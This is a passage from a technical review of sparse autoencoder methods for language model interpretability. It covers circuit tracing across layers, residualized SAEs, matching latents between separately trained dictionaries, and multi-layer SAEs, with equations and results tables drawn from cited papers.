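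The choice of site within a layer is less settled. Lieberum et al. found that inserting a reconstruction of the residual stream raises the loss more than inserting one for an attention or MLP output, although the FVU is about the same. They suspect this is because all later layers depend on the stream, while a single sublayer's output is only a small part of it. McDougall et al. saw the same pattern in Gemma 3. He et al. reported the reverse for Llama, where residual-stream SAEs generally did better than the others on every measure, including loss increase. They guess that the cause is cross-layer superposition, since a sublayer may write only a fraction of a feature. Nobody has explained why Gemma and Llama differ, so a user who plans to insert reconstructions should measure the loss increase at each site.

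### Tracing a circuit from layer to layer

Circuit analysis, in which researchers trace step by step how a model computes a particular output, is the use that most clearly requires dictionaries at many layers. Lieberum and colleagues call a comprehensive suite of SAEs essential for this, and say they want to scale up the work in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

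They start from the fact that an activation vector is exactly its reconstruction plus whatever the SAE missed:

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$$

If we keep the error $\epsilon$, we can write every activation in the model in terms of latents and errors without changing the model's behaviour. Each latent and error then becomes a node in a graph, and the task is to find the nodes that matter.

Take two inputs, "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is how much $m$ changes when the model runs on the singular sentence but $a$ has the value it would have had in the plural one:

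$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{singular}} \mid a = a_{\text{plural}}) - m(x_{\text{singular}}) \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{plural}} - a_{\text{singular}})$$

Measuring this effect directly requires running the model separately for each node. The approximation on the right estimates it for all nodes with two forward passes and one backward pass. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so they sum gradients at ten points between the two values, which is slower but more accurate. They keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold and select the connections between them in a similar way.

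One of their circuits is for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" although "managers" is closer. Near the input, latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Some later latents promote any verb form that matches the subject. Others detect the start of the relative clause and pass information about the subject to the end of the clause, where the verb is due. The circuit overlaps heavily with the one for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", which suggests that the model handles the two constructions similarly. A dictionary at one layer could have contained the latents for the subject's number or those for the verb form, but it couldn't have shown how information passes between them.

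The circuit has 86 nodes, few enough for a person to annotate, but it explains only part of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues measure this with a score called faithfulness. They set every node outside the circuit $C$ to its average value and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1, and this one scores 0.21. Averaged over four kinds of agreement, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the model's performance, while it takes about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The comparison with neurons is a bit generous, because some of the nodes are errors, and an error node is an entire vector that nobody has interpreted. When the researchers removed the residual-stream errors, the model's performance collapsed.

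Latents at several layers can also be edited together. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using data in which every professor was male and every nurse female. On balanced data, it predicted gender better than profession. A person then reviewed the latents in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, a method called SHIFT. Accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, and to 93.1 percent after retraining, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing neurons instead of latents raised accuracy to only 75.5 percent.

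### Repeated content and compounding error

The main objection to per-layer dictionaries is that they repeat one another, because most of what a dictionary at layer 12 has to reconstruct was already in the residual stream at layer 11. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) found that in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, a linear prediction from an earlier layer explains a large fraction of the variance at a later one, though less as the layers get farther apart.

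McDougall and colleagues found duplicate latents when they tried to initialize a multi-layer dictionary from several single-layer ones. The combined set contained latents from different layers that stood for roughly the same concept, so they had to go through the layers in order and, for each latent they took, remove the most similar latents in later layers. The total number of latents in a suite therefore overstates how many different features it covers, by an amount that depends on how one matches latents between layers.

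Errors are a more serious problem when several dictionaries are used in the same run of a model. Once an SAE replaces the activations at layer 6 with an imperfect reconstruction, layers 7 to 12 compute from slightly wrong inputs. The SAE at layer 12 then receives a vector unlike those it was trained on, and adds its own error. A commenter on Bloom's post asked what would happen with all twelve SAEs inserted at once, and worried that the combined damage might exceed the sum of the individual losses. Bloom had not tried it, but had seen errors from earlier layers propagate.

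Poduval and colleagues tested this. They define overinteraction as the loss increase from replacing a set of layers $S$ together, minus the sum of the loss increases from replacing each layer alone:

$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

This would be positive if errors amplified one another, but for ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B it was strongly negative, especially at low $k$. The four reconstructions together did less damage than their separate effects would suggest, plausibly because they lose much of the same content, which can only be lost once. The total damage is still large. With ordinary SAEs at four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B, the loss rose by 1.59 to 2.37, whereas inserting any one of Bloom's SAEs into GPT-2 small raised it by at most about 0.27. The models aren't closely comparable, but an increase of more than 1.5 means the model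 is no longer predicting text in anything like its normal way.

### Training only on what is new

Poduval and colleagues propose to remove the repeated content before training. For each pair of successive selected layers, they fit an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset, that predicts the later stream from the earlier one. The SAE at the later layer then trains only on what the prediction missed. Write $h_m$ for the stream at the $m$-th selected layer:

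$$h_{m+1} \approx A_m h_m + c_m, \qquad r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

A regression on 500,000 tokens gives the matrix $A_m$ and offset $c_m$. The remainder $r_{m+1}$, divided by its typical size $\sigma_{m+1}$, is the new SAE's target. The first selected layer has no earlier selected layer to predict it from, so its SAE trains on the activation minus its mean.

Suppose the stream at layer 6 is $(2, 1)$ and the map predicts $(3, 1.5)$ for layer 12. If the actual vector at layer 12 is $(3, 2.5)$, the remainder is $(0, 1)$. An ordinary SAE at layer 12 would have to encode all of $(3, 2.5)$, but a residualized SAE (ReSAE) only has to encode the remainder.

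To get back to a full activation, one adds the SAE's output $\hat{z}$ to the prediction from the reconstructed earlier layer:

$$\hat{h}_{m+1} = A_m \hat{h}_m + c_m + \sigma_{m+1}\,\hat{z}_{m+1}$$

Subtracting predictions also limits compounding error. When the ReSAEs run together, each one subtracts a prediction based on the previous reconstruction. If an error at layer 6 changes layer 12 as the map predicts, the subtraction removes most of that change before the layer 12 SAE receives its input.

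Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs of the same size (65,536 latents per selected layer) after training both on 500 million tokens. In Pythia-1.4B they used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 and varied $k$ from 40 to 320. In Gemma-2-9B they fixed $k$ at 160 and selected every fourth, sixth or eighth layer between layers 2 and 26. They inserted the reconstructions in two ways. In the teacher-forced test, every SAE receives the activation from an undisturbed run of the model. In the sequential test, each SAE receives the activation as changed by the earlier replacements, as happens when someone uses several SAEs together.

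In Pythia, the ReSAEs explained less of the variance in the original activations than ordinary SAEs did (78.0 to 86.4 percent, compared with 82.3 to 90.2 percent), but they gave a lower loss at every $k$ in the teacher-forced test. At $k = 320$ their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model. Their decoder directions also overlapped less. In the sequential test, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest values of $k$, and ReSAEs did better at 160 and 320. The ReSAEs' overinteraction was closer to zero at $k = 80$ and above, which makes their joint effect easier to predict. This isn't in itself an improvement, because at low $k$ the ordinary SAEs had both the most negative overinteraction and the lower loss.

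The results for Gemma are more clearly in favor of ReSAEs. The loss increase in the first row covers all three layer spacings, and the other rows are for every fourth layer:

| Gemma-2-9B, $k = 160$ | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss increase, sequential test (lower is better) | 1.59 to 2.37 | 0.74 to 1.09 |
| Accuracy of a classifier using one latent | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| Accuracy of a classifier using five latents | 0.865 | 0.901 |
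| Targeted perturbation, one budget for all layers | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| Targeted perturbation, equal budget per layer | 0.220 | 0.252 |

Targeted perturbation measures whether removing the latents for one concept changes the classifier for that concept and leaves the others alone.

A ReSAE's lower loss may come partly from using more latents per reconstruction. By the equation for $\hat{h}_{m+1}$, the reconstruction at layer 18, the fourth selected layer, sums contributions from all four dictionaries, so it uses about $4k$ active latents, while an ordinary SAE there uses about $k$. Both methods use the same total number of latents across the four layers. But replacing the whole stream at layer 18 overwrites the earlier replacements, so the model's loss in the teacher-forced test should depend only on the reconstruction at that layer. Comparing the methods with equal numbers of latents per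 reconstruction would show how much of the gain comes from training on the remainder.

Even the better figure for Gemma, an increase of 0.74, is too large for anyone who wants a faithful replacement of the model's activations. ReSAEs also did worse on a task similar to SHIFT, a prominent application of circuit analysis, in which researchers remove the latents for a misleading attribute and check whether a classifier improves. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs usually scored higher. At $k = 160$, with the same number of latents removed at each layer, they scored −0.013 and the ReSAEs −0.124, where a negative score means that the edit made the classifier worse. Poduval and colleagues suggest that removing residualized latents at several layers also removes information the classifier needs.

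Training on the remainder also gives users less freedom to choose a layer. If layer 3 writes a feature that persists to layer 12 in a linearly predictable way, an ordinary dictionary at layer 12 can have a latent for it. The ReSAE at layer 12 isn't trained to reconstruct that feature, so a user would have to look for it in the layer 6 dictionary.

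## Matching latents between separately trained dictionaries

To follow a feature through a suite of per-layer dictionaries, researchers have to match the dictionaries' latents. They cannot do this by index because, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, an SAE's latents have no inherent order. Shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way does not change what the SAE computes. Researchers therefore compare the latents themselves, and which ones correspond depends on the method of comparison.

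### Comparing directions

The cheapest method compares decoder directions. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a feature that no layer alters should keep its direction. With all directions scaled to length one, the match for latent $i$ at layer 8 is the latent at layer 9 with the highest cosine similarity:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \; d_i^{(8)} \cdot d_j^{(9)}$$

This takes only the SAEs' weights and no text. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, use this rule, which lets several latents share a partner. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, don't allow sharing. They look for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of the two whole dictionaries that has the smallest total squared distance between partners. For directions of length one, this is the pairing with the highest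 total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i d_i^{(8)} \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^{(9)}$$

Standard algorithms solve this problem without trying every pairing.

The two rules can disagree even with three latents per layer. Suppose the cosine similarities are:

| | P (layer 9) | Q (layer 9) | R (layer 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (layer 8) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0 |
| B (layer 8) | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0 |
| C (layer 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

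Under the nearest-neighbour rule, A and B both match P, C matches R, and Q looks like a new feature. One-to-one assignment allows only one latent to match P. Pairing A with P and B with Q gives a total of 0.94 + 0.17 + 0.95 = 2.06, while pairing A with Q and B with P gives 0.87 + 0.87 + 0.95 = 2.69. The assignment therefore uses the second pairing, even though A's nearest neighbour is P. If the layer 9 dictionary has merged A and B into one latent, the nearest-neighbour matches are correct and the assignment's match for Q is spurious. The cosines alone can't show whether this happened. The nearest-neighbour matches also depend on the direction of comparison. Working backward from layer 9, P and Q both match A, and B has no match.

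Balagansky and colleagues also take account of how strongly latents fire. The SAEs they use, from Gemma Scope, have a learned threshold $\theta$ for each latent, which outputs zero unless its input exceeds that threshold. The thresholds grow with depth, roughly as the vectors in the residual stream do. "Folding" moves this scale into the weights:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = \frac{W_{\text{enc}}}{\theta}, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = \theta\, W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \theta' = 1$$

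with each latent's weights divided or multiplied by its own threshold. The SAE's output stays the same, but the decoder directions now differ in length. In the comparison of decoders, each cosine is in effect multiplied by both latents' thresholds. Suppose A and P have thresholds of 4 and all the other latents have thresholds of 1. Pairing A with P now contributes 16 × 0.94, or about 15, and the assignment switches to A–P and B–Q.

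It isn't clear that folding helps much in practice. Balagansky and colleagues show that it lowers the distance between folded weights, but this is guaranteed because the folded assignment minimises that distance. Their better evidence is that latents matched with folding fire together more often and that GPT-4o mini rates their descriptions as more alike. Laptev and colleagues later found that folding hardly changed which pairs the assignment chose between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, though converting activations from one layer's scale to the next did help. In the same test, nearest-neighbour matches predicted the next layer's activations better than any one-to-one assignment.

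### How many latents have a match

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, tried matching latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, but dropped this method after unpromising early results. They worried that the organisation of the residual stream might change with depth, and that comparing weights doesn't show how latents behave on real text. Instead, they ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and Bloom's SAEs and compared the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers, about 6 billion pairs. Their measures included Pearson correlation and two directional measures, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how often the earlier latent was active when the later one fired, and sufficiency is how often the later latent fired when the earlier one did.

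One of the researchers set the cutoff for a match at a correlation of 0.95, after reading descriptions of paired latents and adjusting the cutoff until the pairs seemed to mean the same thing. By that standard, more than half of the latents at each layer have no match in the next, and in the later layers about 80 percent have none. Some latents last across several layers, such as one for the word "panic", which has a close match at every step from layer 0 to layer 6, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

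The one-directional measures also revealed relationships that one-to-one matching cannot express. For example, a layer 2 latent for Estonia behaves like a logical AND of two layer 1 latents, one for Baltic countries and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. It almost never fires unless both are active.

Balagansky and colleagues measured how matches decline with distance between layers in Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries with about 16,000 latents. They matched latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 to those in every later layer, and GPT-4o mini compared the descriptions of each matched pair, rating them as the same, possibly the same or different. Similarity fell gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Over short distances, chaining matches between adjacent layers worked about as well as matching the two end layers directly, but the results diverged over longer distances.

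Before layer 10, almost no pairs received the "same" label. The choice of SAEs may be part of the reason, since L0 fluctuates between 59 and 141 across the dictionaries for the first six layers. When Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more even L0, the matches predicted the next layer better. The descriptions are another weak point. In GPT-2, Balcells and colleagues found pairs of latents that correlate at 0.99 but have unrelated automatic descriptions. One latent was described as being about cushioning but fires on the words "pad" and "pads".

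In GPT-2, matches become less common toward the end of the model, while in Gemma they become more common after layer 10. The papers differ in model, SAE type and test, so we can't conclude that either trend holds for transformers in general.

Balagansky and colleagues also used matches to skip a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, assigned each latent's activation to its match at the next layer, and decoded. From layer 10 on, this raised the loss only slightly, but reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction unchanged did at least as well. The small increase is therefore mostly evidence that neighbouring layers have similar activations.

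### Following and steering a chain

Laptev and colleagues looked for the origin of latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream by finding each latent's nearest neighbours in the previous layer's stream and in the current layer's attention and MLP outputs. A close match in the previous stream suggests that the feature was already there, while a close match only in the MLP output suggests that the MLP created it. After layer 18, fewer latents seemed to come from the MLP and more from the previous layer. Overall, however, the largest group was latents with no active predecessor.

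They then checked the matches by intervention. Removing a latent's nearest predecessor switched the latent off considerably more often than removing one picked at random from its five nearest, so cosine similarity carries causal information. When a latent had active predecessors in both the stream and a sublayer, switching it off usually required removing all of them.

Repeatedly matching a latent to its nearest neighbour in an earlier layer gives a chain through the whole model, called a flow graph. One flow graph starts from a layer 24 latent for the standard model of particle physics and stays on that subject back to about layer 4, but at layer 0 it reaches a latent described as being about neglect or care in families. A chain needs a similarity cutoff because every latent has a nearest neighbour, even when none is similar to it.

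Laptev and colleagues tested the chains by trying to keep scientific content out of Gemma's continuations of a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. They picked ten physics latents, nine from layers 18 to 24, traced their chains, and kept the latents whose meaning remained relevant. GPT-4o mini rated the continuations for scientific content and coherence. Suppressing the chains' latents at a given layer and all earlier layers gave better combined scores than suppressing them at one layer, and it worked over a wider range of strengths than suppressing only the original ten.

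Promoting a topic was less successful. Steering along chains built from layer 12 latents for themes such as weddings or religion usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. Neither experiment isolates the benefit of matching, because the chains also let the researchers adjust more latents at more layers. A fairer control would steer the same number of latents on the same topic, chosen layer by layer from their descriptions.

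The chains were perhaps more useful for explaining odd results. For example, steering with a layer 12 latent for London was known to produce text about fashion and exhibitions, and that latent's chain runs through fashion latents in the earlier layers.

### What cosine similarity misses

Later work suggests that a high cosine is good evidence that two latents are connected, but a low cosine is only weak evidence that they aren't. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a latent in the layer 7 stream and a latent in the layer 8 MLP output jointly predict a latent in the layer 8 stream. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the predicted latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 met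 this threshold.

When the MLP latent had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target, 70 percent of the triples passed. But in 88 percent of all the triples that passed, neither earlier latent had a cosine that high with the target, and in 62 percent neither reached 0.4. In a check on Gemma 3 4B that covered only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates, neither earlier latent reached 0.7 in 53.6 percent of the triples that passed.

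Droste and colleagues were looking for causal links between latents, and a latent need not resemble the latents that cause it. For example, a latent for "physics" and an MLP latent for "prize" might together produce a latent for Nobel laureates that points in a different direction from both. Their result is therefore evidence against using cosine similarity to trace circuits, but weaker evidence against using it to find a feature that passes through layers unchanged.

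Even for a feature that does pass through, comparing directions and comparing firing patterns can lead to opposite conclusions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents in dictionaries with perfect reconstruction can have identical directions and never fire together, or fire in exact proportion and have directions at right angles. As an example of the first case, one dictionary could use a single latent for a feature while another uses two latents with the same direction, each for different contexts.

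Suvorikova and colleagues instead allow partial matches, using optimal transport, a method for moving the weight of one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Each latent's weight is its average squared activation. In two dictionaries for the same layer of a tiny story-writing model, 98.75 percent of the weight of one latent for family words goes to a single latent in the other dictionary, but makes up only 54.76 percent of that second latent's weight. The second latent evidently covers more than the first, which a yes-or-no match would not show. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that even a large fraction doesn't establish that two latents mean the same thing.

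Optimal transport can also match latents between layers. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare latents by the hidden states on which they fire. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, a language model judged more of the pairs matched by this method to be similar than pairs matched by competing methods, including when matching the first layer to the last. However, they sampled only 100 pairs per setting, and the language model judged the pairs from captions, which have the weakness already described.

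### Two dictionaries at one layer also disagree

These match rates need a baseline, because even two dictionaries trained on the same layer don't fully match. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on identical data in an identical order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, 42 percent of latents were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared.

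Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the second dictionary has no similar latent. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. If the second dictionary had been trained on the next layer, a researcher might have concluded that the model had deleted the features missing from it.

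Agreement seems to be higher in GPT-2's residual stream. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on it at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, and compared only their decoder directions. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries. Most latents are either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. The unstable ones tend to fire rarely, on word fragments or punctuation, and removing them harms the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

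The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching makes little difference to these baselines. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules produced almost the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978, and Paulo and Belrose also found little difference.

Balcells and colleagues trained only one dictionary per layer, so their results don't show how many latents would have failed their test between two dictionaries at the same layer. Their L1-trained SAEs are more stable than TopK ones, which would reduce failures, but their required correlation of 0.95 is much stricter than a cosine of 0.7, which would increase them. Their "more than half" therefore includes both features that really change between layers and mismatches caused by training, in unknown proportions.

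The gradual decline over five layers probably reflects changes in the model, although these could be changes in direction as well as features disappearing. Comparing layer 10 directly with layer 15 involves two dictionaries, as does comparing it with layer 11, so accidents of training should lower both match rates by about the same amount. The absolute match rates are less trustworthy, because Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. This probably made the matches closer than they would be between independent dictionaries.

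Balcells and colleagues checked whether features missing from the next dictionary were really gone. If that dictionary had merely failed to represent a feature, the feature's direction should appear in the dictionary's reconstruction error. They found no sign of this and suggested that the features had perhaps split or merged. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, taken together, span much the same subspace in every run, but each dictionary divides it differently.

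Suppose one dictionary has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has latents along $(2, 2, -1)/3$, $(-1, 2, 2)/3$ and $(2, -1, 2)/3$. Both sets span the whole space, but no latent in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other. With a cosine cutoff of 0.7, no latents match, so every feature seems to be missing from the other dictionary, even though the reconstruction error could still be zero.

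A study could train two dictionaries at each layer and compare the match rate within a layer to the rate between layers, which would show how much of the mismatch between layers comes from training the dictionaries separately. It could also test whether matched latents have similar effects on the model's output when removed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs do, alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs with similar effects rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

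## One dictionary trained on the activations of every layer

The multi-layer SAE (MLSAE) of Lawson and colleagues uses the same dictionary at every layer, so latents don't have to be matched between layers. To follow latent 4,000 through the model, a researcher only has to plot its activation at each layer, without choosing a similarity cutoff or solving an assignment problem.

Using a single dictionary also removes the differences due to random seeds that make separately trained dictionaries hard to compare. If an MLSAE latent fires at layer 8 but not at layer 9, the activations must have changed. The feature may have disappeared or changed direction.

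The dictionary is also much smaller than a set of separate ones, with 65,536 latents for all 24 layers of Pythia-410M. It's less clear how sharing affects coverage of rare concepts. A concept that persists through the model gives the dictionary one training example per layer each time it appears in the text, which should help. But features found only in the early layers take up latents that a middle-layer dictionary could use for something else. Lawson and colleagues didn't measure coverage of rare concepts, so we don't know whether one very wide dictionary at a single layer would cover them better.

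### An earlier dictionary for BERT

Training one dictionary on every layer predates SAEs for language models. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They reasoned that every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so the vector at any depth is a sum of the lower layers' outputs, and one set of directions should work for all layers.

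Their method has no encoder. To find the coefficients $\alpha$ for an activation vector $x$, they solve an optimisation problem:

$$\alpha(x) = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \Phi\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary's directions. They ran 1,000 iterations of a standard algorithm to solve this for a batch of 200 vectors, adjusted $\Phi$ by one step, and repeated the cycle 200,000 times. This took about two days on one consumer graphics card and used around 40 million vectors. An SAE replaces the inner search with a single pass through the encoder, which makes far more data affordable. Lawson and colleagues trained their smallest MLSAEs on about six billion vectors.

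One direction in the BERT dictionary responds to the word "left". At layer 0 it is equally active for every sense of the word, but by layer 4 it separates the verb (as in "he left") from the other uses almost perfectly. A classifier using only this direction's coefficient identifies the verbs with an F1 score of 96.5 (F1 combines precision and recall). BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scores 96.3, though it must tag every word, not just "left".

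Another direction responds to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". Yun and colleagues counted how many of its 200 strongest activations at each of several layers fit this description. None did at layers 4 and 6, 64.5 percent did at layer 8, and 95.5 percent did at layer 10. At the lower layers, the direction responds to parts of the pattern, such as numbers and parentheses.

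In any shared dictionary, a latent keeps the same index at every layer, but what makes it fire may differ between layers, so a description written from layer 10 examples could be wrong at layer 6. Anyone who uses an MLSAE to follow a feature should check the latent's examples at each layer separately.

Yun and colleagues also plotted how strongly each direction fires at each layer, using the average of its 1,000 highest coefficients there. They concluded from the smooth curves that strong early features are carried to the end of the model with gradually declining weight. But a smooth curve doesn't show that a feature persists at any one word, because the 1,000 highest coefficients at layer 3 and at layer 9 can come from different words. Lawson and colleagues measured this token by token and found instead that most latents were active at a single layer for a given prompt.

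### Training, step by step

Lawson and colleagues trained mainly on Pythia models, using a TopK SAE much like OpenAI's. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Run the language model on 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens and collect the residual stream after every layer. The embeddings before the first layer are left out, and so are special tokens such as end-of-text markers.
2. Treat each collected vector as a separate training example. Pythia-70M has six layers, so a batch of 131,072 tokens gives nearly 800,000 examples, with the same number from each layer.
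3. Standardise the vectors to zero mean and unit variance.
4. Encode each vector, keep its $k$ largest latents, decode, and undo the standardisation.
5. Compute the loss, update the weights, and rescale every decoder direction to length one.

The TopK rule applies separately to each layer's activation vector. With $k = 32$ and six layers, one token can therefore activate as few as 32 different latents, if the same ones fire at every layer, or as many as 192, if no latent fires at more than one layer.

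The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\text{Var}(x)} + \frac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

The first part of the loss is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Squared error alone would favor late layers over early ones, because vectors in the residual stream grow with depth. Suppose the variance is 4 at an early layer and 400 at a late one, and the SAE fails to explain 10 percent of it at both. The squared errors are then 0.4 and 40. Reducing the unexplained share at the late layer from 10 to 9.9 percent would lower the total squared error as much as reconstructing the early layer perfectly. Dividing by the variance gives the same percentage error the same weight at every layer.

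The second part revives dead latents, as in OpenAI's recipe. $e$ is the error left by the live latents, and $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of that error from the dead ones. A latent that still fires at any one layer counts as alive. Lawson and colleagues didn't divide this term by the variance, so the large vectors of the last layer still dominate it, and they suspect that this caused some problems. Wider dictionaries generally reconstruct better, but in Pythia-70M the last layer's FVU rose at the largest expansion factors, as did the share of dead latents.

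### Results on eight models

For their main comparison, Lawson and colleagues trained MLSAEs with an expansion factor of 64 and $k = 32$ on a billion tokens each, then tested them on a million tokens of new text. The loss increases are averages over layers:

| Model | FVU | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 |
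| Pythia-1B | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

The Pythia results are encouraging because they hardly change with model size. An MLSAE with the same expansion factor explains about as much of the variance in the largest model tested as in the smallest, even though the largest has 20 times as many parameters and four times as many layers.

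The results are less consistent outside the Pythia family. Gemma's loss increase of 1.483 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 4.4 on (geometric) average. Gemma's MLSAE improved more slowly than the others, so Lawson and colleagues kept training it to about 2.5 billion tokens before measuring this increase. Llama has the worst FVU in the table but the smallest loss increase, so whatever its MLSAE fails to reconstruct apparently matters little for predicting the next token. There is no explanation of why the two models differ so much, and a user couldn't have guessed either loss increase from the FVU.

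### How close to separate dictionaries?

An MLSAE is useful only if sharing one dictionary across layers doesn't ruin the reconstruction. To check this, Lawson and colleagues trained single-layer SAEs on Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M with the same width, $k$ and training text. They then tested each one on the activations of every layer.

Each single-layer SAE did best on the layer it was trained on. The MLSAE performed about as well at each layer as the SAE trained for that layer, and its results varied less across layers than those of any single-layer SAE. Lawson and colleagues therefore call the two approaches comparable. That seems fair for these three models, and it favors sharing a dictionary, since in Pythia-410M separate dictionaries need many times as many latents to perform as well, although sharing does not save training compute.

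This claim needs qualifying because the comparison leaves out the last layer. Lawson and colleagues argue that activations there represent only the model's next-token prediction, so their structure is probably very different and could distort comparisons between layers. That is a reasonable argument for analyzing the last layer separately, but a dictionary for every layer has to include it, and the MLSAE's trouble with dead latents also occurred there. The averages in the table above cover all layers, so they can't be compared directly with the figures from the single-layer comparison.

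The comparison with single-layer SAEs also covers only small models. Gemma and Llama have the two highest FVUs in the table, but Lawson and colleagues trained no single-layer SAEs on either. We can't tell whether sharing a dictionary across layers raises the FVU on these models or whether a single-layer SAE with $k = 32$ would have done just as badly.

For GPT-2 small, they consider the MLSAE's loss increase similar to published results for single-layer dictionaries, but Bloom's SAEs appear to raise the loss considerably less. Inserting any one of them raised it by at most about 0.27, compared with the MLSAE's average of 0.759. Bloom's dictionaries for the later layers have more active latents, which accounts for some of the gap. But the one for layer 4 has an L0 of 33, almost the same as the MLSAE, and raised the loss by only about 0.14. The test texts differ, the MLSAE's average includes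 the last layer, and Bloom's loss figures are themselves uncertain, so the gap doesn't measure how much sharing a dictionary across layers raises the loss. It is still enough to doubt that the MLSAE performs comparably to single-layer dictionaries beyond the three models tested side by side.

Finally, the comparison covers only reconstruction. It doesn't test whether an MLSAE's latents are as easy for people to understand as a single-layer SAE's, which matters because the same latent may have to be used in quite different contexts at different layers.

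### Looking for duplicates

Training an MLSAE might produce six versions of a latent, each firing at a different layer, instead of one latent that works at every layer. Reconstruction would be fine, but latents would again have to be matched across layers, this time within a single dictionary. The risk is real, since McDougall and colleagues had to remove such duplicates from their pooled latents.

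Lawson and colleagues looked for such copies by computing the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of every pair of latents, since copies should have a high similarity. To judge what counts as high, they generated two sets of artificial directions for comparison.

The negative control is a set of independent random directions, as many as the MLSAE has latents, and represents a dictionary whose latents are unrelated. Cosines between random directions in $d$ dimensions cluster around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.044 for Pythia-70M.

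The positive control imitates a dictionary full of copies. It starts with a smaller set of random vectors, one for every $L$ latents in a model with $L$ layers, copies each $L$ times, and adds fresh noise to each copy. If $u$ is the original vector and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the noise in two of its copies, all with entries of variance 1, then

$$\cos(u + \varepsilon_1,\, u + \varepsilon_2) \approx \frac{\|u\|^2}{\|u + \varepsilon\|^2} \approx \frac{d}{2d} = 0.5$$

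so the copies produce a second peak near 0.5. The peak is tiny. For Pythia-70M it contains about 82,000 of 537 million pairs, and one can see it only on a logarithmic scale.

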